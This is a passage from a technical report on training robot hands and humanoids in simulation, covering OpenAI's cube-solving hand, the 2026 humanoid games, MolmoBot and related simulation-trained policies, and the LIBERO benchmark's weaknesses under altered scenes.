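With only ten trials, these rates are very uncertain. Two successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Still, the hand was fairly reliable at individual moves. If every move is equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance of completing 43 moves implies that each move succeeds about 96% of the time. Small chances of failure also add up for a robot clearing twenty items from a table, but the hand could not pick up a cube it had dropped.

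The hand could recover from smaller mistakes. When it turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back and tried again. The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still turn and flip the cube, although they did not measure how often it succeeded. In simulation, when they disabled a random joint partway through a trial, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell as the network adjusted. This suggests that the policy had learned more than a fixed set of movements, though only for turning one kind of object.

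### The dispute and what happened next

The psychologist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's announcement misleading. Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* reports that his main complaint was that the hand relied on a solver and had not worked out for itself how to solve the cube. He also pointed to the 20% success rate on the hardest cubes. Other critics objected to the Bluetooth sensors, according to *Cube Controversy*. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying he was saddened by "all the bad faith criticism".

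OpenAI's announcement had disclosed both the solver and the success rates, so the dispute was mostly about emphasis. Marcus was right that "solving Rubik's Cube" draws attention to the reasoning, which computers could already do, but using a solver does not make the hand's dexterity less impressive. The sensors are a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about jobs. The hand never completed the full sequence without them, and the objects people handle at work seldom have built-in position sensors.

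OpenAI gave up robotics in October 2020. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had worked on the hand, as saying that a shortage of data had held the company back. The hand had 13,000 years of simulated practice, but all of it was with one cube. A new object would have needed a new simulation, whereas text from the web already covered a huge range of subjects. Zaremba said he still believed in the team's approach and thought a company devoted to robotics would have continued.

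*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI formed a new robotics group in 2024 and dissolved it as a separate team in November 2026, moving the researchers elsewhere in the company. OpenAI said this would speed up its work on robots because general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra had proved directly useful for controlling them.

Other researchers continued training robot hands in simulation. *Isaac Gym* (2021) describes a simulator that runs its physics on graphics chips. The paper repeated OpenAI's block task in the simulator but did not try it on a physical hand. *DeXtreme* (2022) used the same simulator to train a policy that could turn a cube with a real hand.

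### The 2026 robot games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026. Gil (2026), in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*, counts 2,056 robots from 666 teams, up from about 500 robots and 280 teams the year before. Of the 51 events, 30 were based on sports and 21 on work in places such as factories, hotels, homes and shops.

News reports give several times for the 100 metres because the robots kept getting faster during the week. Tiangong Ultra, a robot model from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, set all the best times. It ran 9.39 seconds in a qualifying race on 22 August, according to Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026). That beat Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder*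 (2026) reports that other teams using the same model ran 9.34 and 9.32 seconds in the preliminaries.

The 8.86-second time comes from a race on the evening of 25 August. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) calls the race a repechage (a second chance to qualify), while Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) calls it a semi-final. Tiangong Ultra then won the final on 26 August in 8.64 seconds.

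Robots also beat the human records at 400 and 1,500 metres. The human records still stand because the robots ran in separate categories and under different conditions, as Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out. The robots had trouble stopping. The one that ran 9.39 seconds lost its balance after the finish and crashed, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) reports that the robots in the final collapsed one after another once they crossed the line, and that helpers carried some away on stretchers.

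### How a robot learns to run

Engineers usually train a running policy much as OpenAI trained its hand. A simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. Many times a second, the policy receives the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the body and the desired running speed, and outputs a target position for each joint. The reward goes up when the robot holds that speed and stays upright, and goes down when it wastes energy. Engineers often add a reward for moving like a recorded human runner, which rules out strange gaits that would damage the machine.

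They also randomise the simulator. From one attempt to the next, the ground may be more slippery, the robot heavier or its motors weaker, and something may shove it from the side. A policy that keeps the robot running under all these conditions has a good chance of working on a real track.

Tiangong Ultra's training probably followed a similar pattern. Guo Yijie, who leads its development, briefly described his team's approach in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026). The team trains its robots with human motion data so that they can adjust their posture to their surroundings and recover from disturbances. The training includes getting up after a fall.

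Running transfers well partly because engineers know most of what the simulator has to include. They built the robot, so they can measure its limbs and test its motors. Joint angles and tilt are also easy to simulate. Touch is much harder to simulate, so Andrychowicz and colleagues did not use the sensors in their hand's fingertips. Each sensor measured the fluid pressure in a small balloon, and that pressure changed with the temperature and the weather as well as with touch.

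The ground is simple too. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is easier for robots than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". A hard, level track doesn't move when a foot pushes on it, so friction is the main thing the simulator can get wrong. Running is also repetitive, so if one stride goes slightly wrong, the policy can correct it on the next under almost the same conditions.

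### Beans, cables and bottle caps

The rules of the games suggest what the organisers thought robots could do alone. Gil reports that robots had to act autonomously in the basic running races, football, table tennis and dancing. Teams could use remote control in weightlifting, kickboxing and jumping. They could generally choose either mode in the work events, but a task done by remote control earned half credit.

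Eight of the work events tested hand skills. Beijing Daily's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026) reports that fully autonomous teams won four of them: assembling with a power tool, weighing powder, building with blocks and moving beans with tweezers. Teams that were not fully autonomous won the other four, which were opening bottles, unpacking boxes, driving in nails and connecting cables.

The half credit could matter a lot in the bean event. A student from Beijing Jiaotong University came third by remotely controlling a robot that moved 71 beans, up from 33 in the preliminary round a week earlier. If the judges halved her count, an autonomous robot could have beaten her with 36. An autonomous robot could therefore win without being as good with tweezers as a robot controlled by a person.

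The four events won by remote control may be more informative. A subsidiary of the robot maker AgiBot won all of them, along with three of the four events won by autonomous robots. It let its robots work alone with powder, blocks and beans, but controlled them remotely for bottle caps, packaging, nails and cables. Remote control halved a team's credit, so the company presumably expected its robots to do less than half as well at those tasks on their own.

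Autonomous robots can manage some difficult contact, though. The team that won the power-tool event had to fit a screwdriver bit into the slot of a screw, and got the error below 0.1 millimetres. Its robot also had to detect when a screw was tight, so the engineers measured the turning force and adjusted it continuously. The arena's lighting caused more trouble than they expected and spoiled their preliminary round, so they collected more data and retrained the vision system before the final. They won after a week of work on one task in one place.

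### Why objects are hard to simulate

A contact between a finger and an object can hold, slip or break. If each of a runner's feet counts as one contact, the two feet have nine possible combinations of these states, while a hand touching an object in ten places has 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The forces change abruptly whenever a contact switches state, so a tiny error in a finger's position can decide whether a cube turns or falls.

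At OpenAI, Akkaya and colleagues modelled the cube as 26 separate pieces that could move in 66 different ways. If one face of a real cube is slightly out of line, the faces next to it may lock, or the cube may give a little and let them turn. The first simulated cube had perfectly sharp edges and locked too easily. The team had to shave about 1.4 millimetres off the edges of each simulated piece before the cube behaved like a real one.

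Domain randomisation works well when the simulator has a number slightly wrong, such as the friction of a block, but less well when the simulator leaves something out. In the 2018 project, the physical hand sometimes got stuck because the edge of the block had caught in a screw hole, which the simulated hand didn't have. Varying the friction would never have taught the policy to avoid screw holes. Random pushes on the block can imitate some missing effects, but only roughly.

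Soft objects are harder still. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each change differently when a robot picks them up, and Understanding AI notes that it is difficult to model them all with one general method. Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, makes a similar point about laundry in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). A running track is predictable, but a shirt may be inside out with one sleeve trapped under something else, and lifting one corner moves the rest.

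Simulated training for hands still has some promise. Akkaya and colleagues barely tried to match the physics of their simulated cube to a real one, yet their policy worked on the real cube some of the time, and its performance kept improving as the simulated cubes became more varied. But that variety took a lot of computation, even for a single rigid object whose shape they knew exactly. A household contains thousands of objects, many of them soft. Researchers may be able to avoid some of the trouble by simulating demonstrations for robot arms with simple grippers, instead of having a five-fingered hand discover everything by trial and error.

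The contrast also bears on Moravec's paradox. Running is at least as old as the skilled use of hands, yet robots have learned it far more easily, so how well engineers can simulate a skill seems to matter more here than its evolutionary age. Erdil could reply that a sprint on a flat track tests only a small part of what animals evolved to do, and the games partly support this. Zhang and Chen report that the winner of the 400-metre obstacle race took 4 minutes 11 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for the winner on the flat. Both robots came from the same Beijing centre. Some of the difference is the time it takes to climb over things, but robots lose much of their advantage on uneven ground.

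### What a running record says about jobs

The sprint is good evidence that a learned policy can control a whole humanoid body at high speed, and that motors can now deliver the necessary power. Balance used to be one of the main obstacles to putting robots in buildings designed for people, so this is progress towards jobs that involve moving around. The speed itself has little value, because Tiangong Ultra averaged about 11.6 metres per second and hardly any job requires a worker to run that fast. Like a car's speed, it also isn't evidence that the machine can do a cleaner's work.

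Most physical jobs depend on the hands. Theophile Gervet, the president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that manipulation is the core unsolved problem in robotics and accounts for over 90% of the value. His company sells robot software, so he has an interest in that figure, but it fits what companies buy humanoids for. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by Gasgoo, estimates that companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. About a third went to entertainment and performance, 27% to research and data collection, 12.8% to manufacturing, and 4.9% to warehousing and logistics.

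Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, describes his own products similarly. Unitree's robots have worked in car factories since 2024, but he says they do only simple assembly, are less efficient than people and need retraining for each new task. Unitree's humanoids are among the most athletic in the world, but that has not been enough to make them good factory workers.

A race that lasts seconds also doesn't show how well a robot uses its hands or whether it can work a shift of several hours. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can now work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool down, according to an analyst quoted in Understanding AI. A legged robot usually falls over if its motors stop, which is dangerous for anyone nearby. Wheeled robots avoid this problem but cannot climb stairs. Employers may therefore prefer a slower, wheeled robot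 for many jobs.

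## Robot arms trained only on simulated demonstrations

When OpenAI gave up robotics in 2020, Zaremba blamed a shortage of data, and roboticists still disagree about how large that shortage is. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known estimate in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). In March 2026, a team led by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI showed that robot arms could learn to move unfamiliar objects from simulated demonstrations alone. This result weakens Goldberg's argument as it applies to simple tasks, but not yet as it applies to handling cloth or liquids, or to tasks that need carefully controlled force.

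### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. At 250 words a minute, day and night, that comes to about 13 trillion words. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of covered about one year. If robots need as much data as chatbots, and companies keep collecting a year's worth every year, a general-purpose robot would be about 100,000 years away.

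Goldberg doesn't expect to wait that long. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says he wants to reset expectations, and predicts only that humanoid surgeons and butlers won't arrive within ten years. His calculation also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot movement, although nobody knows how much of either a robot needs. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than chatbots because physical skills are more complex. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence as saying that the datasets used to train models on several kinds of data, such as images and text, are 10 to 100 times larger than his company's recordings.

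Companies have also started collecting data faster. The 10,000 hours behind π0 come to just over a year, which matches Goldberg's figure. Generalist AI's *GEN-0*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, and the company's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, reports half a million, or 57 years. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used over 100,000 hours of what its developers call "embodiment-free" data, which probably means people collected it with hand-held grippers instead of robots. By Goldberg's measure, the gap shrank from 100,000-fold to less than 2,000-fold within a year of his article.

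The roboticist Chris Paxton had answered an earlier version of the argument in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. He assumed that a robot needs 2 trillion useful tokens, the small pieces of data that language models learn from, and that it collects ten a second. One robot would need about 6,300 years. No robot collects useful data every second, so he multiplied by ten and rounded up to 70,000 years. A thousand robots would need 70 years. He assumed that simulated data would cut this tenfold and video of people tenfold again, to 0.7 years, and put the cost at about a billion dollars.

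The two divisions by ten are too generous. If each year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten of video, the total is 21 years of data, not 100, so the thousand robots would need more than three years. Paxton warns that he is assuming the different sources "stack". Three years is still far less than 100,000, mainly because he assumes a thousand robots.

Hours may be the wrong thing to count anyway. Generalist AI's half a million hours of recordings are nearly twice as long as a 30-year-old has lived, yet the company acknowledges that its model "does not solve all tasks". The recordings may lack variety, or the model may learn less from each hour than a person does, as Erdil's argument would suggest. Variety certainly matters. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data from its robots, but the data covers only package sorting.

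### Three ways to get more

Teleoperation produces exactly the kind of data a robot needs, but slowly. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton predicts that data will eventually solve robotics but that people won't be able to supply enough of it by teleoperation.

Video of people is much more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, though precise three-dimensional finger movements are very hard to work out from flat video.

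Simulation is cheap and gives the exact position of every object. Goldberg accepts that it works for walking and backflips, but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation, where errors of less than a millimetre can matter. He would rather use conventional engineering to get robots working at narrow jobs, such as sorting packages, and record what they do. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells robots of this kind, so he has a financial interest in this approach.

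### How a computer makes 1.7 million demonstrations

Deshpande, Guru and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoB0T*, describe a program that makes demonstrations without human operators. It goes through these steps for each one:

1. It picks one of more than 200,000 ready-made indoor scenes and adds objects for the robot to handle.
2. It randomises the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions, much as OpenAI did for its robot hand.
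3. It chooses a grip from a stored list for that object, after ruling out those the arm can't reach and those that would make the gripper hit something.
4. A script moves the arm through fixed stages, such as approaching, gripping, lifting and placing. The program adds small random errors to these movements, shifting the gripper by up to 2 centimetres.
5. If the object slips, the script starts again. The program throws away runs that fail or need more than three retries.

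The script succeeds in about 80% of attempts to pick something up with the tabletop arm, but only about 25% of attempts to open things such as drawers. The failures matter little because they cost almost nothing. With 100 graphics chips, the program produces more than 88 hours of successful robot experience per hour. The full set has 1.7 million demonstrations from about 94,000 scenes and lasts 5,704 hours, but took less than three days to generate on those chips. At the team's estimate of $2 to $5 per hour of data, it would have cost between about $11,000 and $29,000. DROID, a public dataset that people recorded by teleoperating the same kind of arm, has 350 hours.

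The team then trained a vision-language-action model, MolmoBot, to imitate the script. The script reads the position of every object from the simulator, but MolmoBot has to work from images. On the tabletop arm, it receives the instruction, the angles of the arm's joints, and images from two cameras, one on the wrist and one near the table. Each camera provides a current image and one from half a second earlier. MolmoBot outputs the next 16 arm movements, and the arm carries out eight of them before the model receives new images.

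MolmoBot is built on Molmo2, a model already trained on images, video and text. During robot training, the team froze the part of the network that processes images, so that it could not adapt to the peculiarities of simulated pictures.

### Results on two physical robots

The main test used a Franka arm fixed in place in four real rooms, one of them at a different institution. In each room the team set ten tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket, and gave every policy three attempts at each. The comparison policies were versions of π0 and π0.5 whose developers had trained them on more than 10,000 hours of real data and then fine-tuned them on DROID. The team also trained a network with the same design as π0 on the simulated demonstrations alone, and called it MolmoBot-Pi0. The success rates were:

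| Room | MolmoBot (simulated data) | MolmoBot-Pi0 (simulated data) | π0.5 (real data) | π0 (real data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 90% | 60% | 27% | 3% |
| Kitchen | 70% | 53% | 63% | 20% |
| Bedroom | 87% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Office | 70% | 50% | 57% | 13% |
| All 120 trials | 79% | 47% | 39% | 9% |

The comparison between MolmoBot-Pi0 and π0 is the most informative, because the two networks have the same design. MolmoBot-Pi0, trained on simulated data, had a success rate of 47%, compared with 9% for π0, so the data must account for most of the difference. However, the simulated data and the tabletop test were both limited to moving objects, whereas π0's real data covered a wider range of skills.

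MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 also depends on where the camera is placed. In the kitchen, the camera was near the robot's shoulder, as in the DROID recordings, and MolmoBot led by only 21 successes to 19. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that π0.5 is much more sensitive than MolmoBot to the camera's position. Coping with a badly placed camera is useful, but it is a different ability from handling objects well.

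Results varied a lot between tasks. MolmoBot moved a pill bottle onto a towel or into a basket in all six attempts, while π0.5 failed every time. With a mug on a crowded kitchen table, MolmoBot failed all six attempts and π0.5 succeeded in four. MolmoBot put a lint roller on a towel all three times but never got it into a basket. These individual results are rough because each task had only three attempts. The overall rate is more reliable but still low for a job. A robot that moved each item correctly 79% of the time and could not recover from its mistakes would clear a table of twenty items without a failure about 1% of the time.

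The other robot was a Rainbow RB-Y1, which has wheels and two arms. Using a policy trained only to open doors, it tried three real doors, three times each. It grasped the handle in four of the nine trials and opened the door in two, both times the same door. Hardware faults affected five trials, so the policy may be better than these results suggest. But the two doors it never opened had their handles on the right, which was less common in the training data. In simulation, the same policy opened 78% of doors. The team gives success rates for this robot's other tasks only in simulation. There, a policy trained on all of them picked up objects 45% of the time and opened cabinets and drawers 25% of the time.

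### Why imitation breaks down off the demonstrated path

Compounding error affects simulated demonstrations as much as real ones, and simple arithmetic shows how bad it can get. Suppose a task takes T steps, and at each step on the demonstrated path the policy has a probability e of making a mistake. In the worst case, one mistake takes the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, and it gets every later step wrong too. A mistake at the start then spoils all T steps, a mistake one step later spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

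e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than eT². Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples this limit. If the demonstrations also show the robot how to recover, a mistake spoils only the step on which it happens, and the expected total is just eT.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, a policy that can recover makes one wrong step on average, or about five if recovering takes five steps instead of one. For a policy that can't recover, the eT² limit is 100 wrong steps, which is every step. The exact worst case is about 37, because the robot can leave the path only once.

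Real policies usually do better than the worst case, because a gripper that is slightly off centre often still closes on the object. They may also learn to recover from some errors without anyone planning it. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, MIT professor Russ Tedrake describes a robot that learned to core and slice apples. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers previously had to program.

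Simulation makes it easy to include recoveries from mistakes in the training data. MolmoBot's demonstrations include random errors that push the arm off its path, and the script then steers it back. When the arm drops an object, the demonstration includes another attempt, and the team made these retries three times as likely to appear in training. People could also record recoveries by teleoperation, but they would have to be paid for the time they spent making mistakes.

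### A humanoid that fetches a bowl

Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach in *FetchMan*, using a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. A script made 150,000 demonstrations in about as many simulated scenes. The policy succeeded in 40% of simulated tests when trained on 5,000 demonstrations and in 67% when trained on 50,000. Training on all 150,000 brought no further gain.

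The team blames this ceiling partly on compounding error and partly on information the policy lacks. The script tracks its current stage, such as approaching the bowl or closing the gripper, but the policy has only the current camera images and joint readings. The policy often began to grasp while the bowl was still out of reach. A standard remedy for compounding error is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011. The policy acts, and an expert then labels each situation it reached with the right action. DAgger would not have helped much here, because the expert's labels also depended on the hidden stage.

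The team used reinforcement learning instead. The simulator ran eight attempts from the same starting point, with small random differences in the robot's actions. An attempt scored 1 if the robot lifted the bowl and 0 otherwise. This training raised the success rate in simulation from 67% to 83%. On the physical robot, successes rose from 17 to 22 out of 30, but with so few trials the difference could easily be chance. The same training barely improved the policy that had learned from 5,000 demonstrations, so the robot apparently needs to be fairly good at a task before it can learn much from practice.

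The policy set the walking speed and standing height, and a separate, already trained controller moved the robot's legs. When the team extended the method to many kinds of object, success in simulation fell to 62%. They also tried that version on the physical robot, but report only that it fetched several kinds of object less reliably.

### One demonstration against sixty

*SimScale* (Dai, Lin et al., November 2026) compared simulated and real demonstrations on a two-armed robot. The tasks were putting a pot on a cooktop, hanging a mug on a mug tree, and putting a charger in a drawer and closing it. For each task, a person recorded one demonstration in a simulator. AI agents then wrote programs to vary the objects. For mugs, they studied pictures and wrote a program that generates mugs with different heights, widths and handles. Other agents checked that the program covered the common designs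 and that its mugs were physically plausible. The system then adapted the single demonstration to each new object and position.

The policies trained on real data learned from 60 demonstrations per task, using three of the five sets of objects that later appeared in the tests. The policies trained in simulation were trained on none of the five, yet they scored 30 points higher on average with one type of network and 24 points higher with another. On objects new to both groups, the simulation-trained policies scored 46 points higher. With 160 simulated objects and 16,000 demonstrations per task, their scores rose above 96% on all three tasks.

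Those scores include partial credit. A robot that picked up the charger and opened the drawer got 0.7 even if it never put the charger inside, so a score of 96% could mean that the robot finished the task only 87% of the time. The comparison also measures human effort rather than the value of a single demonstration, because the policies trained in simulation learned from thousands of demonstrations and those trained on real ones learned from 60. A company willing to pay for several thousand real demonstrations might get a different result.

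The team also weighed the physical robot's parts, recorded how its joints responded to commands, and adjusted the simulated arms to match. They did this only once, and it is far less work than recording demonstrations, but it means the simulator was less generic than the phrase "no real-world data" suggests.

### Is the simulator still the barrier?

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that the barrier is "less about an irreducible domain gap and more about access" to large, varied and open simulations. They are mostly right about picking up rigid objects with a simple gripper, so Goldberg's view that simulation doesn't seem to work for dexterous tasks now needs an exception for tasks of this kind.

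Their own experiments support the claim about scale better than the one about variety. When they trained policies only to pick things up, more demonstrations led to more success on the physical arm. Adding kinds of object soon stopped helping, and adding scenes made little difference. They suggest that a few kinds of object already provide enough shapes for learning to grip. Dai and colleagues found that the wrong variety can hurt. Policies trained on objects designed by GPT-6 Astra averaged 43%, against 85% for those trained on SimScale's objects, even though the GPT-6 Astra objects looked more varied. Many of them had shapes that no real pot or mug would have.

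Policies trained in simulation can also fail on real robots for reasons that have little to do with physics. Dai and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write programs for the same three tasks. The programs succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation, but policies trained on their demonstrations almost always failed on the physical robot. The programs had paused oddly while moving the arms and had often reached for objects that the wrist camera couldn't see.

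When Rayyan and colleagues replaced the FetchMan policy's image-processing network with one called SigLIP, the policy still succeeded 42% of the time in simulation but failed all ten of its physical walking trials. MolmoBot, however, works well on a physical arm with a SigLIP network. The two teams also disagree about whether a policy should output joint positions or changes in position. A team starting on a new robot therefore has no standard method to rely on yet, and it can't tell from a good score in simulation whether its policy will work on the physical robot.

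The choice of tasks is the main reason for caution. None of the three projects tested a physical robot on folding cloth, pouring liquid or pressing with a controlled force. The robot only had to put things on the towel in the bedroom, and the charger went into a drawer, not a socket. Putting a banana in a basket also leaves plenty of room for error. In MolmoBot's simulated tests, an object counted as being in a bowl once the bowl supported half its weight, and two objects counted as next to each other if they were within 5 centimetres. A simulator can get friction somewhat wrong and still teach such tasks. Opening a door requires the robot to keep its grip while it pulls along an arc, and MolmoBot did worst at this on physical hardware.

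MIT CSAIL reports that Daniela Rus of MIT, who argued in a 2025 debate that data would solve robotics, said models built from the laws of physics cannot capture tasks like folding laundry at all. Conventional simulators are such models, so if she is right, robots will have to learn laundry from recordings of real cloth. Deshpande and colleagues are more hopeful that better simulators will help with soft objects and more complicated contact. They left these out for now because they could only use tasks they could simulate accurately, and they expect people to keep collecting real data for tasks that can't be simulated that well. Those tasks include much of a cleaner's work, such as making beds, wringing out cloths and scrubbing pans.

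## The LIBERO test, where small changes undo high scores

A policy that succeeds in the conditions it was trained on may have learned how to pick up a bottle, or only how to move the arm when the camera shows one particular scene. A high score on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark widely used to compare robot policies, does little to distinguish the two. Many policies score above 95% on it, but when two research groups changed details such as the camera angle and the positions of objects in 2025, some of these policies dropped below 20%, or even to zero. The best policies of 2026 handle a changed view much better, but they still mostly fail when given an unfamiliar instruction in a familiar scene.

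### The same tasks in training and testing

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, created 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm and recorded 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each. The simulator counts a run as a success once conditions such as "the bowl is on the plate" hold. Later work mostly reports scores on 40 of the tasks, in four sets of ten:

- Spatial: the robot puts one of two identical bowls on a plate, and only the bowl's location shows which one is meant.
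- Object: the robot picks up and places a different object in each task.
- Goal: the objects and their positions stay the same, but the robot has to do something different with them.
- Long: each task takes several steps.

Liu and colleagues designed LIBERO to study whether a robot could learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones, not whether it could work in a new kitchen. Researchers now usually train a policy on all the tasks in a set at once and then test it on the same tasks.

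*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) breaks a task down into its instruction, visual surroundings, objects, starting positions and success condition. In the usual LIBERO set-up, only the starting positions differ between training and testing, and by too little for a person to see. A policy could therefore score almost perfectly by memorising one movement for each scene and replaying it, whereas a policy that generalises would work out the movement from the objects' positions and the instruction. Most real policies fall between these two, and LIBERO's standard score doesn't show how much they rely on memorisation.

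### Moving the camera and the arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things about the tasks: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image noise and the object layout. It then tested existing policies on 10,030 altered tasks.

Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose lowered scores most. π0 scored 94% on standard LIBERO, but 14% when the camera moved and 6% when the arm started in a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of the openly available model OpenVLA, dropped from 97% to 56% with the camera change and 32% with the pose change. It lost less than ten points when the lighting or the background changed.

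Some of these changes were large, such as putting the camera twice as far away or swinging it a long way around the scene. A low score on such variants doesn't show that a policy would fail if someone moved the camera by a centimetre. Still, a person could do the task from any of these viewpoints.

Part of the problem is easy to fix. When the outside camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 56% with a wrist camera and only 10% without one. More varied training data also helped. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations from altered scenes, its score under camera changes rose from 56% to 93%, but its score with a new starting pose rose only from 22% to 30%.

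### Policies that ignore the instruction

Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm, possibly because the policies often made little use of them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its score on the Object tasks hardly changed, although it fell significantly on the Long ones. They also asked policies for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the policies tended to go for the original object.

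Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour. When they took the salad dressing out of the scene, the arm reached for the place where it usually stood and grasped at nothing. When the instruction was a string of random letters, the arm fetched the salad dressing anyway. One policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but failed when told to do both.

The random-letter instructions are weaker evidence than they look, because the policies had no way to flag a meaningless instruction, and doing the usual task was a fairly reasonable response. Asking for the tomato sauce is a better test because a correct action was available, and the policies didn't take it.

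Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, explain how training can produce this. Each recording contains many different images but only one instruction. If a scene nearly always comes with the same instruction, the network can predict the demonstrated actions from the images alone, and training does little to make it use the words.

LIBERO-PRO includes two kinds of change that defeat memorised movements. One swaps the positions of objects, and the other requires the robot to handle a different object in the same scene. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on both. π0.5 did better in one case, scoring 38% on the Goal tasks after the objects had moved. Scores for object layout changes in LIBERO-Plus were much higher (69% for π0), partly because some of those changes only added objects to the scene.

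### Scores in 2026

In *JEPA-WAM*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) trained policies to predict both how the scene would change and what the robot should do next. They also added this kind of training to π0.5. In the table below, the π0 and OpenVLA-OFT scores come from Fei and colleagues, and the other two columns come from Lin and colleagues. Neither π0.5 policy had trained on the altered tasks.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | π0.5 with added prediction |
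|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard LIBERO) | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Camera | 13.8% | 56.4% | 69.4% | 66.0% |
| Starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% | 75.3% | 82.0% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 79.5% | 82.6% | 86.5% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 84.3% | 88.3% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% | 86.2% | 88.3% |
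| Average of the seven changes | 56.1% | 71.4% | 84.5% | 86.3% |

All four policies look about equally good on standard LIBERO, but their averages on the altered tasks range from 56% to 86%. So the best policies no longer collapse as policies did in 2025, though they still score more than ten points lower on the altered tasks than on the standard ones. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar gap for a version of another recent policy, ABot-M0, which scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the altered ones.

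LIBERO-PRO has proved much harder. Xu and colleagues report that π0.5 averages 11% on its two hardest kinds of change, and 1% or less when the instruction names a different object. Their method trains the part of the network that produces movements, first without instructions and then with them. Its best version averages 27%.

The training data is probably part of the reason. Xu and colleagues also ran a simulated pick-and-place test in which the layouts, camera positions and instructions all varied, so a policy had to use the instructions even with familiar objects. π0.5 succeeded 84% of the time with familiar objects, 70% with new objects and 86% with new containers, but only 50% with new objects in a new environment. The same model can therefore follow instructions fairly well when its training requires it to, but it still often fails when several things change at once.

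Policies that score high on other simulated benchmarks can have the same weakness. *XPolicyLab* (2026) lists the ten best policies on the ordinary version of RoboTwin, a set of 50 two-armed tasks. The leader, FastWAM, succeeds 77.8% of the time on that version but only 1.9% when the scenes are randomised, the lowest of the ten. π0.5 ranks third on the ordinary version but has by far the highest randomised score, at 46.0%.

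### Does the pattern hold on physical robots?

Lin and colleagues tested policies on five tasks with a physical two-armed robot, then changed the background or the objects' starting positions. π0's average score fell from 52% to 23%, while π0.5's fell only from 78% to 73%. π0.5, the newer model, was also much less sensitive to such changes in simulation.

Wider tests need many places and many people. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) set up a network of evaluators at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm. A central server picks two of seven policies at random, without telling the evaluator which ones. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction of their choice, runs both policies from the same starting arrangement, and records which did better.

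To turn 612 such comparisons into a ranking, they started from the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ, and sets the probability that policy A beats policy B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

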